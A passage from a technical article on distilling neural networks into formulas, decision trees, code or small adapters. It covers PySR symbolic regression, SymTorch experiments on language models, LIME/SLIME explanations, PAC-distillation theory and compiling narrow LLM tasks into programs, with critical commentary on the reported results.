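3. It copies the winner and makes a random change (a mutation), such as altering a constant, swapping + for ×, inserting a node or cutting off a branch. About 1% of the time it instead takes two winners and exchanges branches between them (a crossover). From x·x + 3 and 2·sin(y), a crossover could produce x·x + sin(y) and 2·3.
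4. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population, not the worst. This helps to stop the population from settling on one form too early.
5. After 300,000 such changes, PySR simplifies the formulas algebraically and tunes their constants with a standard numerical optimizer.
6. Some formulas move between populations, and the search repeats.

If we ignore its length penalty, PySR keeps a mutation that raises a formula's error by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/(0.1·T)), where the "temperature" T falls from 1 to 0 during each round. It therefore keeps a mutation that adds 0.1 to the error 37% of the time at the start of a round and almost never near the end.

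A formula with the right form but the wrong constants can have a larger error than one with the wrong form, so without constant fitting the search could easily discard the right form. The search simplifies formulas only occasionally because some useful formulas are one symbol away from a pointless one. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, but changing one symbol gives x·x − x·y.

PySR penalizes formulas whose lengths are already common in the population, so the search keeps working on short and long formulas at once. Throughout the search, PySR records the most accurate formula it has found at each length. Dropping any formula that is no more accurate than a shorter one leaves the Pareto front of error against length.

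### Choosing one formula from the front

To choose from the front, PySR can give each formula j a score that compares it with the next simpler one:

scoreⱼ = −ln(lossⱼ / lossⱼ₋₁) / (complexityⱼ − complexityⱼ₋₁).

The loss is the error on the sampled points, so the score is the proportional drop in error per extra node. Suppose a search produced this front:

| Formula | Complexity | Loss | Score |
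|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1 | 1.0 | none |
| 1.9x | 3 | 0.40 | ln(2.5)/2 = 0.46 |
| x·x + 0.5 | 5 | 0.010 | ln(40)/2 = 1.84 |
| x·x + 0.1x + 0.48 | 9 | 0.008 | ln(1.25)/4 = 0.06 |

The winner is x·x + 0.5, because its two extra nodes cut the loss by a factor of 40. The longest formula has the lowest loss, but its four additional nodes cut the loss by only another fifth. PySR's default rule also excludes any formula whose loss is more than 1.5 times the lowest. Here the limit is 0.012, so x·x + 0.5 still wins. If the longest formula had a loss of 0.005, the limit would be 0.0075 and PySR would choose it instead.

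The error on the sampled points may also be the wrong error to minimize. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) looked for inputs that make a control system violate its safety requirements, a task called falsification. Their test system was a magnet floating above a coil. They trained a small network to predict the rate of change of the magnet's state, then fitted formulas to the network with PySR's search engine, because their optimizer works much better with a formula.

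The formula with 30 nodes matched the rates of change best. But when Kötz and colleagues used each formula to simulate a whole trajectory, one with 23 nodes stayed closer to the recorded data. A simulation starts each step from the result of the last, so small errors in the same direction can add up to more than larger errors that cancel out. Kötz and colleagues therefore chose the formula with the lowest trajectory error. The network had trained on the recorded trajectories, so the formulas might rank differently on new ones.

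*The Degeneracy Distillery* (2026) fits formulas to coordinates that a network has learned. One of its two selection rules picks the formula that changes the final loss least when substituted for the network's output, regardless of length.

### Splitting the network into small pieces

Symbolic regression becomes much harder with each additional input variable, so researchers usually fit formulas to parts of the network that have few inputs. This approach goes back to *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020), which used graph networks as teachers. A graph network can represent a system of particles as points with connections between them. For every pair of particles, one small network computes a list of numbers called a message. The graph network adds up the messages arriving at each particle, and another small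 network turns the total into an acceleration. This resembles Newtonian mechanics, where the sum of the forces on a particle determines its acceleration.

Suppose the message formula and the acceleration formula each have a billion candidates. Someone who sees only the final accelerations has to test pairs of formulas, and there are 10¹⁸ pairs. A trained graph network also supplies the intermediate messages, so two separate searches of a billion candidates each are enough.

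Cranmer and colleagues recovered several known force laws this way. They also found a new formula for the density of matter around a clump of dark matter, given the neighbouring clumps. Its average error was 0.088, against 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. In a further test they hid the densest clumps, 20% of the data, from both the network and the formula:

| | Error on training data | Error on hidden clumps |
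|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was less accurate than its teacher network on the kind of data the network was trained on, but much more accurate on other data. Cranmer and colleagues took the formula's form from the network but refitted its constants to the true densities, so the formula was not purely a copy.

*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) turned the approach into a general tool. It records the inputs and outputs of any chosen part of a network and uses PySR to fit a formula to each output separately. It can then replace that part with the formulas, and the rest of the network can continue training.

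Tan and colleagues first repeated the force-law experiments, with four particles in two dimensions and four laws: electric charge, a spring, and forces proportional to 1/r and 1/r². A force in two dimensions has two components, but the messages in a standard graph network had 100. So they also tried several ways of making the messages more compact, then fitted formulas to the two most important message components. That gave eight formulas for each type of network:

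| Messages | Formulas with the correct form | Network's error on 1/r² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 components | 4 of 8 | 24.1 |
| 100, with a penalty on their size | 6 of 8 | 21.7 |
| 100, with a penalty based on KL divergence | 4 of 8 | 57.8 |
| 2 components from the start | 8 of 8 | 25.3 |
| 100, pruned to 2 during training | 8 of 8 | 23.8 |

The success counts are generous, since they include formulas with a small extra constant or a missing direction. Even by these counts, half of the standard network's formulas failed, although it predicted accelerations about as well as the pruned network. It had presumably spread a simple law over many components, so no single component followed a simple formula. A failed fit is therefore weak evidence that the underlying behaviour is complicated.

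For one message in the pruned 1/r² network, candidate formulas with 16, 18 and 20 nodes had losses of 0.0260, 0.0128 and 0.0125. PySR chose the 18-node formula, which is proportional to m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ plus a constant. This is the inverse-square law measured along a slanted direction. The formula omits the mass of the particle that feels the force, because the network can make the same predictions by passing on accelerations instead of forces. In that respect the formula was faithful to the network, though it differed from the textbook force law.

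A teacher can also make up for scarce data. Tan and colleagues trained networks on only ten measurements of a physical system, with a penalty for violating its known differential equation, and then gave PySR 5,000 of each network's outputs. For heat spreading along a rod, PySR found sin(3.144x)·exp(−1.981t), close to the exact solution, sin(πx)·exp(−1.974t). It also recovered the solution for a travelling wave. For a damped oscillator, the formula had the right damping but missed a small phase shift, and its frequency was 19.6 instead of 19.9.

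The last physical example was the Lorenz system, a set of three equations that is a standard example of chaos. Tan and colleagues randomly mixed its three variables to produce ten. Their model had a linear layer that compressed the ten numbers back to three, and a small network that computed how those three change over time. PySR then replaced the small network with three formulas. On later data from the training trajectory, the mean squared error was 8.2 for the network and 15.7 for the formulas, or 12.7 after the linear layer was retrained with the formulas in place. All of these errors are below 0.2% of the variance. But on 200 trajectories with random starting points, both versions with formulas had substantially lower errors than the network.

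This resembles the dark-matter result. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted its single training trajectory. The formulas differed from the Lorenz equations, partly because the linear layer had learned different coordinates. But after conversion to the original coordinates, the formulas reproduced the system's characteristic two-lobed shape.

### Formulas for a language model

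Tan and colleagues then applied the method to arithmetic in Llama-3.2-1B. They asked it to add and multiply three-digit numbers, count the 1s in a string of six binary digits, and convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. PySR fitted formulas to its numerical answers. The correct formula was on the Pareto front for every task except counting, but it never had the best score. For multiplication, the best-scoring formula was

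x₁ · (x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3·sin x₀)).

Tan and colleagues take this to mean that the model mostly multiplies correctly but makes some systematic errors. The formula is poor evidence that the errors are systematic. With the constants as printed, the extra term is smaller than 4 for almost every three-digit x₀, but it reaches the hundreds or more for 132, 223, 842 and 933, where the denominator is almost zero. It is more likely that the term fits one or two wrong answers in the sample than that it describes how the model multiplies. The temperature formula gives about 32 °F for 30 °C, when the right answer is 86 °F, so it is either a misprint or a very bad fit.

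Tan and colleagues cite theorems about what transformers cannot count, but these concern strings of any length, so they do not explain a failure on six digits.

In their other language-model experiment, Tan and colleagues tried to save computation. About half of the layers in a transformer are multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which process each token's activations separately. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, each of the 28 MLPs takes in 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536, far too many for symbolic regression. They therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to reduce the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8. They then used PySR to fit a formula to each of the 8 outputs, with 6,000 samples from Wikipedia text.

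They measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Lower is better, and the original model scored 10.79. They replaced the MLPs that mattered least first:

| MLPs replaced | Perplexity increase: formulas | Compression only | MLP removed | Speed gain with formulas | Memory saved with formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
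| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4% | 158 MB (2.7%) |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 | 9.8% | 630 MB (10.7%) |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 18.7% | 1,103 MB (18.7%) |

The "compression only" column shows results for the original MLP with its inputs and outputs compressed in the same way. This did slightly worse than the formulas, so nearly all the damage came from discarding dimensions. There was an exception near the start of the network, where compressing the second MLP raised perplexity by 4.8 on separate validation text and adding the formulas raised it by 1,982.

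Removing the MLPs without replacing them gave almost the same speed as using the formulas (a gain of 10.3% for four MLPs) and saved exactly the same memory. The formulas reduced the loss of quality by 0.12 points of perplexity for one MLP and 1.27 for four. However, perplexity on real text measures accuracy, not fidelity to the original model.

Tan and colleagues write that the models with one to seven replacements lie on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among models of similar size. Their own measurements support this only up to four. With five replacements the model had a perplexity of 14.21 and processed 5,302 tokens per second, while Llama-3.2-1B had the same perplexity at 6,048. (The two models divide text into tokens differently, so the comparison is rough.)

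Formulas do better when the network has small pieces to begin with, although the examples here are not ordinary language models. *Weights to Code* (2026) uses a transformer designed so that each MLP has only a few separate inputs, and there PySR reliably finds exact expressions such as 2u₁ + u₂. *PRISM-UDE* (Balamurali, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) adds a five-input network to a standard physical model of a transistor, which cuts the prediction error from 70% to 11%. Replacing the network with a single formula raised the error by less than 1.4 percentage points. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) instead splits a trained network into functions of a few variables before it looks for formulas.

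### Fitting one neighbourhood at a time

When no short formula fits the whole region, one can fit a formula to a smaller region around a single input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which does this to explain individual predictions. LIME generates inputs near the chosen one, runs the teacher on them, and fits a linear model to the teacher's outputs, weighting closer inputs more heavily. The coefficients show which features matter most for that prediction.

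SLIME, which Fong and Motani proposed in 2025, fits a formula instead of a linear model and adds real data. SymTorch includes a version of it. For a chosen input x*, it takes the J nearest real inputs and generates synthetic ones at random around x*. It then looks for the formula g that minimizes

Σ π(z)·[f(z) − g(z)]² (over synthetic points) + M·Σ [f(z) − g(z)]² (over real neighbours),

where π(z) = exp(−‖z − x*‖²/σ²). A synthetic point at distance σ from x* has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has a weight of 0.02. Real neighbours all have the weight M, however far away they are, which ties the formula to inputs that actually occur.

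Tan and colleagues compared the two methods on eight datasets, with five inputs from each. Six datasets involved classification, such as predicting whether a tumour is malignant. At the chosen input, SLIME's probabilities were closer to the teacher's in 27 of 30 cases, measured by KL divergence. LIME's were closer in one case, and the other two were ties. Across the neighbourhood, LIME matched the teacher's classification less than half the time in 11 cases, and SLIME did so in 2. On census data, however, SLIME's average cross-entropy was much worse than LIME's, mainly because of one very bad fit.

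The other two datasets involved predicting house prices and concrete strength. For these, Tan and colleagues reported R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. SLIME had the higher R² in all ten cases, but in four of them its R² was still below zero.

LIME's R² was as low as −74, which casts doubt on the comparison. A linear model fitted to the test neighbourhood should do at least about as well as always predicting the average output, which gives an R² of 0. LIME ran with its default settings, so it probably fitted a different neighbourhood, while SLIME trained on points from the test neighbourhood. Some of SLIME's advantage may therefore come from the choice of points rather than from using formulas.

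The right size for a neighbourhood is hard to choose, as *MASALA* (Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues) shows for methods like LIME. Random sampling also adds uncertainty to LIME's explanations, according to *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019). Each SLIME fit in the comparison needed 510 to 600 answers from the teacher, so it would save computation only if many later inputs fell in the same neighbourhood.

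A low error can also be uninformative when the neighbourhood is too easy to fit. The SymTorch tutorial *SupraLocal Interpretable Model Agnostic Explanations (SLIME)* fits a formula to a network that separates two spirals of points. Almost all the weight in the chosen neighbourhood belonged to one class, so the constant 0.9994 already had a loss of only 0.0006. A six-node rule, "1 if x₀ is above 5.84, otherwise 0", reduced the loss to 0.00000004. PySR still chose a 15-node formula containing a cosine, because that formula's loss was exactly zero, which made its score infinite.

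### When a good fit is not what the network computes

A formula can match every sampled output and still describe a different computation. The earlier toy teacher, ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), equals x everywhere between 0 and 1, but the formula x omits the second unit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a faithful interpretation of part of a network as a simpler description whose output stays within a set error on a given task, and notes that the same part can have several such interpretations.

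This matters when someone uses the formula to explain the teacher or predict its behavior elsewhere, but not when the specialist only has to use little compute and stays inside its region. Tan and colleagues cite Vafa and colleagues (2025), who fitted formulas to a model that accurately predicted planetary orbits and found that the formulas implied different force laws for different samples.

Closely matching the teacher network's outputs does not guarantee accuracy. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted a linear model to a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The linear model had a fidelity score of 0.92, but it predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did. The behaviour it failed to copy evidently helped the network predict those costs.

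## Decision trees and the number of examples distillation needs

PySR uses only the teacher's outputs. Someone who has the teacher's weights can also see its activations, which can make a specialist much easier to find when the specialist is a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of questions about the input, where each answer leads either to another question or to an output. For example, the first question in a tree for classifying e-mails could be whether the sender is known. If so, the output is "not spam". If not, the next question is whether the message contains a link, and the output is "spam" if it does and "not spam" otherwise.

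### Trees from answers alone

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN works with any teacher that can be queried. Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of examples near the bottom of the tree, because each question splits the training data. TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far and runs the teacher on them, so it can base every question on at least 1,000 examples. In tests on four datasets, the teacher was a neural network, and trees with at most 15 questions gave the same answer as the network on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. A single question could combine conditions, such as "at least two of these three". On heart-disease data, the tree was right 81.8% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the network and 71.0% for a tree that the standard program C4.5 learned directly from the data.

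*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which extracts trees from networks that play games or control machines. VIPER lets the current tree play, records what the network would have done in each situation, and trains a new tree on all the records so far. It gives more weight to situations where, by the network's estimates, a wrong move would greatly reduce future reward. On the video game Pong, a perfect score took a tree of 769 nodes with this weighting and 7,967 without it. A three-node tree could balance a pole on a moving cart. These results measure reward, so a tree could achieve them while often choosing different moves from the network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's trees often have too many nodes for a person to follow.

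Unlike these two methods, *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) uses the network's internals. It traces which neurons and connections matter for each input and merges the traces into a tree.

### PAC-distillation

Boix-Adserà bases a theory of distillation on a standard definition of learning. In "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, an algorithm receives random inputs from an unknown distribution, each with its correct label. It must output a function whose error rate is at most ε, and it must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. PAC-distillation keeps this requirement but also gives the algorithm the teacher itself:

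| | PAC-learning | PAC-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Sample inputs and their labels f(x) | Sample inputs and the whole function f, including its weights |
| Unknown | The distribution D and the function f | The distribution D |
| Wanted | A function g from a chosen class with Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε | The same |

The algorithm has to work for every distribution and for every f in some class of teachers. The class chosen for g could be, for example, all trees with at most s nodes.

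Distillation is never harder than learning, because anyone with the teacher can compute the labels. But we can learn which inputs are common only from the samples, and rewriting a network as a tree may take a very long time to compute.

Sometimes queries alone remove most of the computation. Suppose the teacher takes d = 100 bits as input but its answer depends on only k = 5 of them. Finding those five from noisy random examples is conjectured to take on the order of dᵏ steps, or 10 billion. With queries, a learner can take two inputs that get different answers and, in one of them, flip half of the bits where they differ. The new answer shows which half contains a relevant bit, so about seven halvings isolate one. Learning the whole function then takes on the order of k·log d + 2ᵏ·log(1/δ) queries, which is around a hundred.

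### Reading a tree from the activations

Decision trees are harder to learn. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) proved in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* that finding a tree as small as the smallest correct one is NP-hard, even with queries. A polynomial-time algorithm for this task would give fast algorithms for many other problems that most researchers believe have none. The result holds even if the algorithm has a complete description of the function, and even if it only has to match the function approximately. Having the model's weights therefore helps only if they have some useful structure.

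The structure that Boix-Adserà uses is the *linear representation property*. Let φ(x) be the list of activations of all m neurons on input x. The property holds for a function h, with bound τ, if there is a list of coefficients w with norm ‖w‖ ≤ τ such that

w · φ(x) = h(x) for every input x.

In other words, a weighted sum of the activations gives h. For a tree, this property must hold for the AND of the conditions along every path from the top, including paths that stop partway. In the e-mail tree, these include "sender unknown" and "sender unknown AND contains a link".

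A network with two neurons illustrates this. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ be 0 or 1, and let the neurons compute ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The second neuron is the AND of x₁ and x₂. The first minus the second gives "x₂ AND NOT x₁", so the coefficients are 1 and −1, and their norm is √2. But no weighted sum gives x₁ alone, because both neurons output zero when x₂ is 0, whatever x₁ is.

Given a network that computes a tree and has the property, the algorithm recovers the tree as follows:

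1. It starts with the empty AND, which is true for every input.
2. It tests each candidate AND by drawing random inputs and fitting a weighted sum of the activations, with norm at most τ, to the AND's value. Such a fit is called a linear probe. For an AND of i conditions, the algorithm keeps the candidate if the mean squared error is below about 1/2ⁱ⁺³.
3. It extends each surviving AND by one more condition, trying every unused bit and its negation, and returns to step 2 until the ANDs are as long as the tree is deep.
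4. For each AND on the list, called S, it uses samples from the region to estimate v(S) = Pr[x satisfies S and f(x) = 1] − Pr[x satisfies S and f(x) = 0].
5. It assembles the tree of at most s nodes that agrees with the teacher most often.

The limit in step 2 shrinks with i because long ANDs are rarely true. On uniformly random bits, an AND of i conditions is true for 1/2ⁱ of inputs, so a probe that always outputs zero has an error of only 1/2ⁱ. The limit is an eighth of that error.

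Steps 2 and 3 avoid most of the computation. With 100 input bits, there are 2.4 billion possible ANDs of five conditions, far too many to test. But Boix-Adserà proves that probes of limited norm can read at most 2³ⁱ⁺⁴·τ²·B² different ANDs of i conditions from one network, where B is the largest norm of φ(x). This bound does not depend on d, so only a few candidates remain after each round, and each has at most 2d extensions. The tree's own paths remain with high probability because the property guarantees that the probes can read them.

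For step 5, suppose that x₁ is 1 on half of the inputs and that the teacher outputs 1 on 90% of those. When x₁ is 0, the teacher always outputs 0. Then v is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40 for "x₁" and −0.50 for "NOT x₁". An endpoint of the tree that outputs 1 adds v to the tree's score, and one that outputs 0 subtracts it. The tree that outputs x₁ therefore scores 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90. The score always equals twice the agreement rate minus 1, so this tree agrees with the teacher on 95% of inputs. The algorithm finds the best tree without listing them all by working out the best subtree of each size below each AND, building larger subtrees from smaller ones.

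### How long it takes

The running-time theorem assumes that the inputs are strings of d bits, that the network computes a tree with s nodes and depth r exactly, and that the linear representation property holds exactly for all the tree's paths. The running time is then polynomial in d, s, m, τ, B, 1/ε, log(1/δ) and 2ʳ. If the inputs are uniformly random, the factor 2ʳ disappears, because cutting the tree off at a depth of about log(s/ε) changes its output on few inputs.

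| What the algorithm uses | Distribution of inputs | Time (dependence on d, s and r) | Size of the tree it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | Any | d^O(log s) | Up to about d^(log s) |
| Queries | Uniform | Polynomial in d, times s^O(log log s) | s |
| Weights with the property | Uniform | Polynomial in d and s | s |
| Weights with the property | Any | Polynomial in d, s and 2ʳ | s |

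For uniform inputs, the gain over queries is small, since log log s is only about 3 for a tree of 1,000 nodes. The gain is larger for other distributions, where the fastest method Koch and colleagues knew for finding a smallest tree takes time exponential in d. At a depth of 10, 2ʳ is only about 1,000. The theorem does not contradict their hardness result, because the linear representation property amounts to assuming that the network has already computed the tree's intermediate steps.

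### Do trained networks have the property?

To test the algorithm, Boix-Adserà generated random trees over 100 input bits, five for each depth from 2 to 5, and trained a five-layer network on each. The training used 100,000 examples, or a million for the deepest trees. The implementation kept the k candidates with the lowest probe error in each round, a simpler rule than the fixed error limit it replaced.

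| Depth | Candidates kept (k) | Correct answers from the extracted trees | ANDs tested | Share of possible ANDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100% for all five | 2,141 | 11% |
| 3 | 50 | 100% for all five | 18,341 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 10 | 74–88% | 6,023 | 0.009% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% for all five | 93,519 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 69–81% | 7,930 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 97–100% | 539,362 | 0.02% |

The search could hardly have found the right paths among billions unless the activations made them easier to read than other ANDs. Even so, it fitted half a million probes to recover a tree of at most 63 nodes. "Correct" here means agreement with the original tree, so the figures measure accuracy, which equals fidelity to the network only if the network learned its tree perfectly. A network trained only on a small tree is also about the most favourable teacher one could choose.

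*Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (Le and Weber, 2026) extended the method to a harder case, computations on graphs (sets of points joined by links), with weaker results. Each point holds one bit and updates it for several rounds, using a small tree that reads its neighbours' bits. A single small tree may not be able to represent the whole computation. For example, no tree of polynomial size can tell whether two given points are at most two links apart. The specialist is therefore a graph network with small trees inside it. Le and Weber's algorithm is efficient only if the number of points is fixed, the rounds are few and the trees are shallow.

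They tested the property directly on graphs of six points. With no limit on the norm, the probes' average error was 0.33 for trees of depth 3. If that is an ordinary mean squared error on values of 0 and 1, always answering 0.5 would do better, with an error of 0.25. With a tight limit, the errors at depths 2 and 3 were 1.9 and 1.3, although always answering 0 would give an error of at most 1. Either the probes needed more training or these networks did not have the property in the form the theorem requires.

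The extracted graph networks were right 63% to 91% of the time. At depth 2, the teacher was perfect and the search tested every possible AND, but the result was only 76% correct. The loss must come from the later steps, which Le and Weber had to approximate because the exact calculation was too large even for six points.

Evidence from language models supports an approximate version of the property. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a linear probe on Llama-3-8B that classifies statements as true or false with 94% accuracy. If the probe outputs 0 or 1, its mean squared error is 0.06, which is above the tree algorithm's limit of 0.004 for an AND of five conditions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. So an extracted tree, like a fitted formula, may not describe how the teacher reaches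 its answers.

Boix-Adserà considers decision trees almost certainly too simple to replace a whole language model, mainly because language models memorize so many facts. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adserà, 2025) tested a richer kind of specialist, a mixture of experts, on single layers. The mixtures were trained to imitate the middle MLPs of three small language models. On activations from Wikipedia text, they did this better than ordinary small MLPs that used as many neurons per input. On random Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance, they had no significant advantage, so the MLPs had the simpler structure only on activations from real text. The tree algorithm runs its probes on uniformly random bits, and a version for language models would probably have to run them on real text instead.

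### How many inputs a perfect match needs

A separate part of the theory is about how many sample inputs distillation needs, regardless of computing time. Its main result covers *perfect distillation*, where the class of specialists can match every teacher in the teacher class as closely as desired.

If the number of possible inputs, N, is finite, distillation needs no examples. Distillation has to work for every distribution over the inputs, so it must be able to achieve a disagreement rate below 1/N even when all N inputs are equally likely. A single disagreement would make the rate 1/N, so the class of specialists must contain an exact copy of the teacher. An algorithm with unlimited time can find that copy without seeing any samples.

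For a countably infinite set of inputs, such as all texts of any length, there may be no specialist that matches the teacher on every input. But one can arrange the inputs in a growing series of finite sets, each with a specialist that matches the teacher on that whole set. The algorithm draws n samples, finds the first set in the series that contains them all, and returns the specialist for that set.

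This fails only if inputs outside the chosen set have a total probability above ε. Then each sample had a chance below 1 − ε of falling inside the set, and all n of them did. The probability of that is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so it is enough to choose n such that

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ.

Since (1 − ε)ⁿ is at most exp(−εn), this holds whenever n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε. For a disagreement rate of at most 1% (ε = 0.01) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), about 300 samples (ln(20)/0.01) are enough.

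The formula does not depend on the size of either class, whereas ordinary learning with the same class of specialists could need millions of labelled examples, or be impossible with any finite number. In general, the formula cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. For example, suppose the teacher always outputs 0 and specialist number i outputs 1 for every whole number above i. If one large number makes up 1% of inputs, the samples don't show how large i has to be until they include that number.

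These 300 samples are not a rule of thumb for real specialists. With a finite set of inputs, the theorem applies only if the class of specialists contains an exact copy of the teacher, and a class of small trees or formulas usually does not. It also does not let the specialists grow as ε shrinks, which is what people normally do when they want a closer match. (Testing one finished specialist leads to a similar formula, but that is a different problem.)

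### When no perfect match exists

When no specialist in the class matches the teacher, the goal of *agnostic* distillation is to find one whose disagreement rate with the teacher is within ε of the lowest in the class. This can require far more samples, and a simple example from Boix-Adserà shows why.

Suppose the teacher outputs 0 on all inputs, and the inputs are arranged in m pairs. Each specialist wrongly outputs 1 on exactly one input from each pair, and the class contains a specialist for every combination of such choices. If one input in each pair is slightly rarer than the other, the best specialist makes all its mistakes on the rarer inputs. The algorithm can determine exactly where each specialist is wrong, but it needs samples to determine which inputs are rarer. It has to do this separately for most of the pairs, and detecting a small difference in frequency takes many samples,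 as with a slightly biased coin.

To succeed 99% of the time, any algorithm needs at least m/(20,000ε²) samples. At ε = 1% that is half a sample per pair, so a million pairs need at least 500,000 samples, compared with 300 for perfect distillation. With infinitely many pairs, no finite number is enough. Having the teacher's weights doesn't help, because they contain no information about how often each input will occur.

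Some classes can be distilled without any examples. In ordinary learning, the VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way) roughly determines how many examples it takes to learn the class. Fan Chen and Sasha Rakhlin pointed out to Boix-Adserà that an existing theorem rules out any similar measure for agnostic distillation.

A specialist that can almost match the teacher is an intermediate case. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) analyses distilling an ensemble of N models into a single one, so that each answer requires running one model instead of N. Some single model can nearly match the ensemble, so the number of unlabelled inputs needed grows roughly as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². At ε = 1%, that is about 100 times fewer inputs.

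### Few samples can still mean a long computation

Distillation can need few samples and still be slow. If a network with d binary inputs computes a tree of s nodes, distilling it into such a tree needs no samples in principle, because there are only 2ᵈ possible inputs to check. Yet Koch and colleagues proved that finding the tree is NP-hard in general. The tree algorithm draws samples because estimating agreement from them is much faster than checking every input.

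In practice, most of the computing time goes into training a specialist by gradient descent, which the sample-size theorems do not describe. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, studied this training for two simple kinds of model. Training on the teacher's outputs led to the same specialist as training on true labels, but faster. In one of the two, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, it is faster because the teacher's outputs are less noisy. If the true probability of a "yes" is 0.7, each label is either 0 or 1, whereas an ideal teacher outputs 0.7 every time. The advantage disappears when the labels contain no randomness. The proof also assumes that the teacher has already found the best possible fit, so a teacher with systematic errors could lead to a different specialist.

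## Turning a recurring language-model task into code or a small add-on

Many programs repeatedly send the same narrow text task to a large language model. In e-mail triage, for example, the model labels each message "immediate" if it needs attention now and "wait" if it does not. Only the e-mail changes, but each one requires a full call to the model. Developers can instead use the large model once to build a replacement that handles later messages with little or no further use of it. The replacement can be a small add-on to a small language model, an ordinary program, or a workflow that calls a model only at fixed points. These replacements can start from a written description or a few recorded runs, while Wang's scheduling specialist needed thousands of logged decisions.

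### Copying a teacher or following a specification

When a function has a written specification, the replacement can be built to match that specification instead of the teacher's outputs. Suppose the specification for e-mail triage counts any message with a deadline today as "immediate", but the teacher labels any message that looks like a newsletter "wait". If a newsletter mentions that registration closes tonight, a perfect copy of the teacher outputs "wait", while a correct implementation of the specification outputs "immediate". Implementing the specification therefore aims at accuracy rather than fidelity to the teacher, and the specification determines the right answer wherever it is clear enough to do so.

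*FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) reports this difference in an experiment with an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. One type of request required the agent to compare the percentage growth of a quantity. In the example run, the agent compared sums instead, which happened to give the right answer. A coding agent then turned that run into written advice for later runs. The advice kept the shortcut, and accuracy on that type of request was 67%, compared with 87% for an agent with no advice. The coding agent also wrote a program from the run and the general wording of the request, and it noticed and corrected the shortcut while planning the program.

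In the first attempt, programs based only on the wording were right 96% of the time, and those based only on a run were right 88% of the time. With better instructions for the coding agent, accuracy from the wording alone rose to 100%. The only benefit of adding a run was then a drop in the average number of model calls from 1.8 to 1.5.

### A small add-on from a written description

Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026), in *Program-as-Weights*, trained a "compiler" that turns a description in English into an add-on for a small language model. For e-mail triage the description can be as short as "Classify if this email requires immediate attention." The system then works as follows:

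1. A language model with 4 billion parameters rewrites the description as a "pseudo-program" of up to 250 tokens. This contains a clearer statement of the task and three to six examples of inputs and outputs.
2. A second 4-billion-parameter model, which Zhang and colleagues trained for this purpose, reads the description and the pseudo-program in one pass. A small network converts its activations into the add-on, called an adapter.
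3. A fixed model with 0.6 billion parameters, the "interpreter", loads the adapter. It reads the pseudo-program followed by an e-mail and generates the answer.

The adapter uses a standard method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which replaces a weight matrix W in the interpreter with

W + BA,

where B has only 64 columns and A only 64 rows. For a matrix of 1,024 by 3,072, this means storing about 262,000 new numbers instead of 3.1 million. The compiler does not choose even these numbers one by one. It has 64 ready-made versions of A and of B for each type of matrix, and it only chooses how to mix them:

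A = Σₙ αₙAₙ and B = Σₙ βₙBₙ.

Zhang and colleagues also tried several more flexible designs. All of them did worse, and they have no clear explanation for this.

The compiler learned from FuzzyBench, a set of 10 million examples written by OpenAI's gpt-5.2, each with a description, an input and an output. Training adjusted the second model, the small network and the ready-made matrices so that the interpreter assigned a higher probability to gpt-5.2's outputs. This took about 72 hours on three graphics processors, but a new function needs no further training. Compiling one takes 2.3 seconds on the researchers' server and 4.1 seconds through their public website. The adapter takes up 23 MB, and all the functions on a computer share one copy of the interpreter, which is about 430 MB when compressed. A laptop can run the interpreter at about 30 tokens per second, so processing later e-mails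 requires no calls to gpt-5.2.

The table shows how often each method's output exactly matched the reference output, on FuzzyBench and on 1,618 descriptions that visitors to the website had written:

| Method | FuzzyBench | Visitors' descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2, the teacher | 96.1% | |
| gpt-oss-20B with a prompt | 85.5% | |
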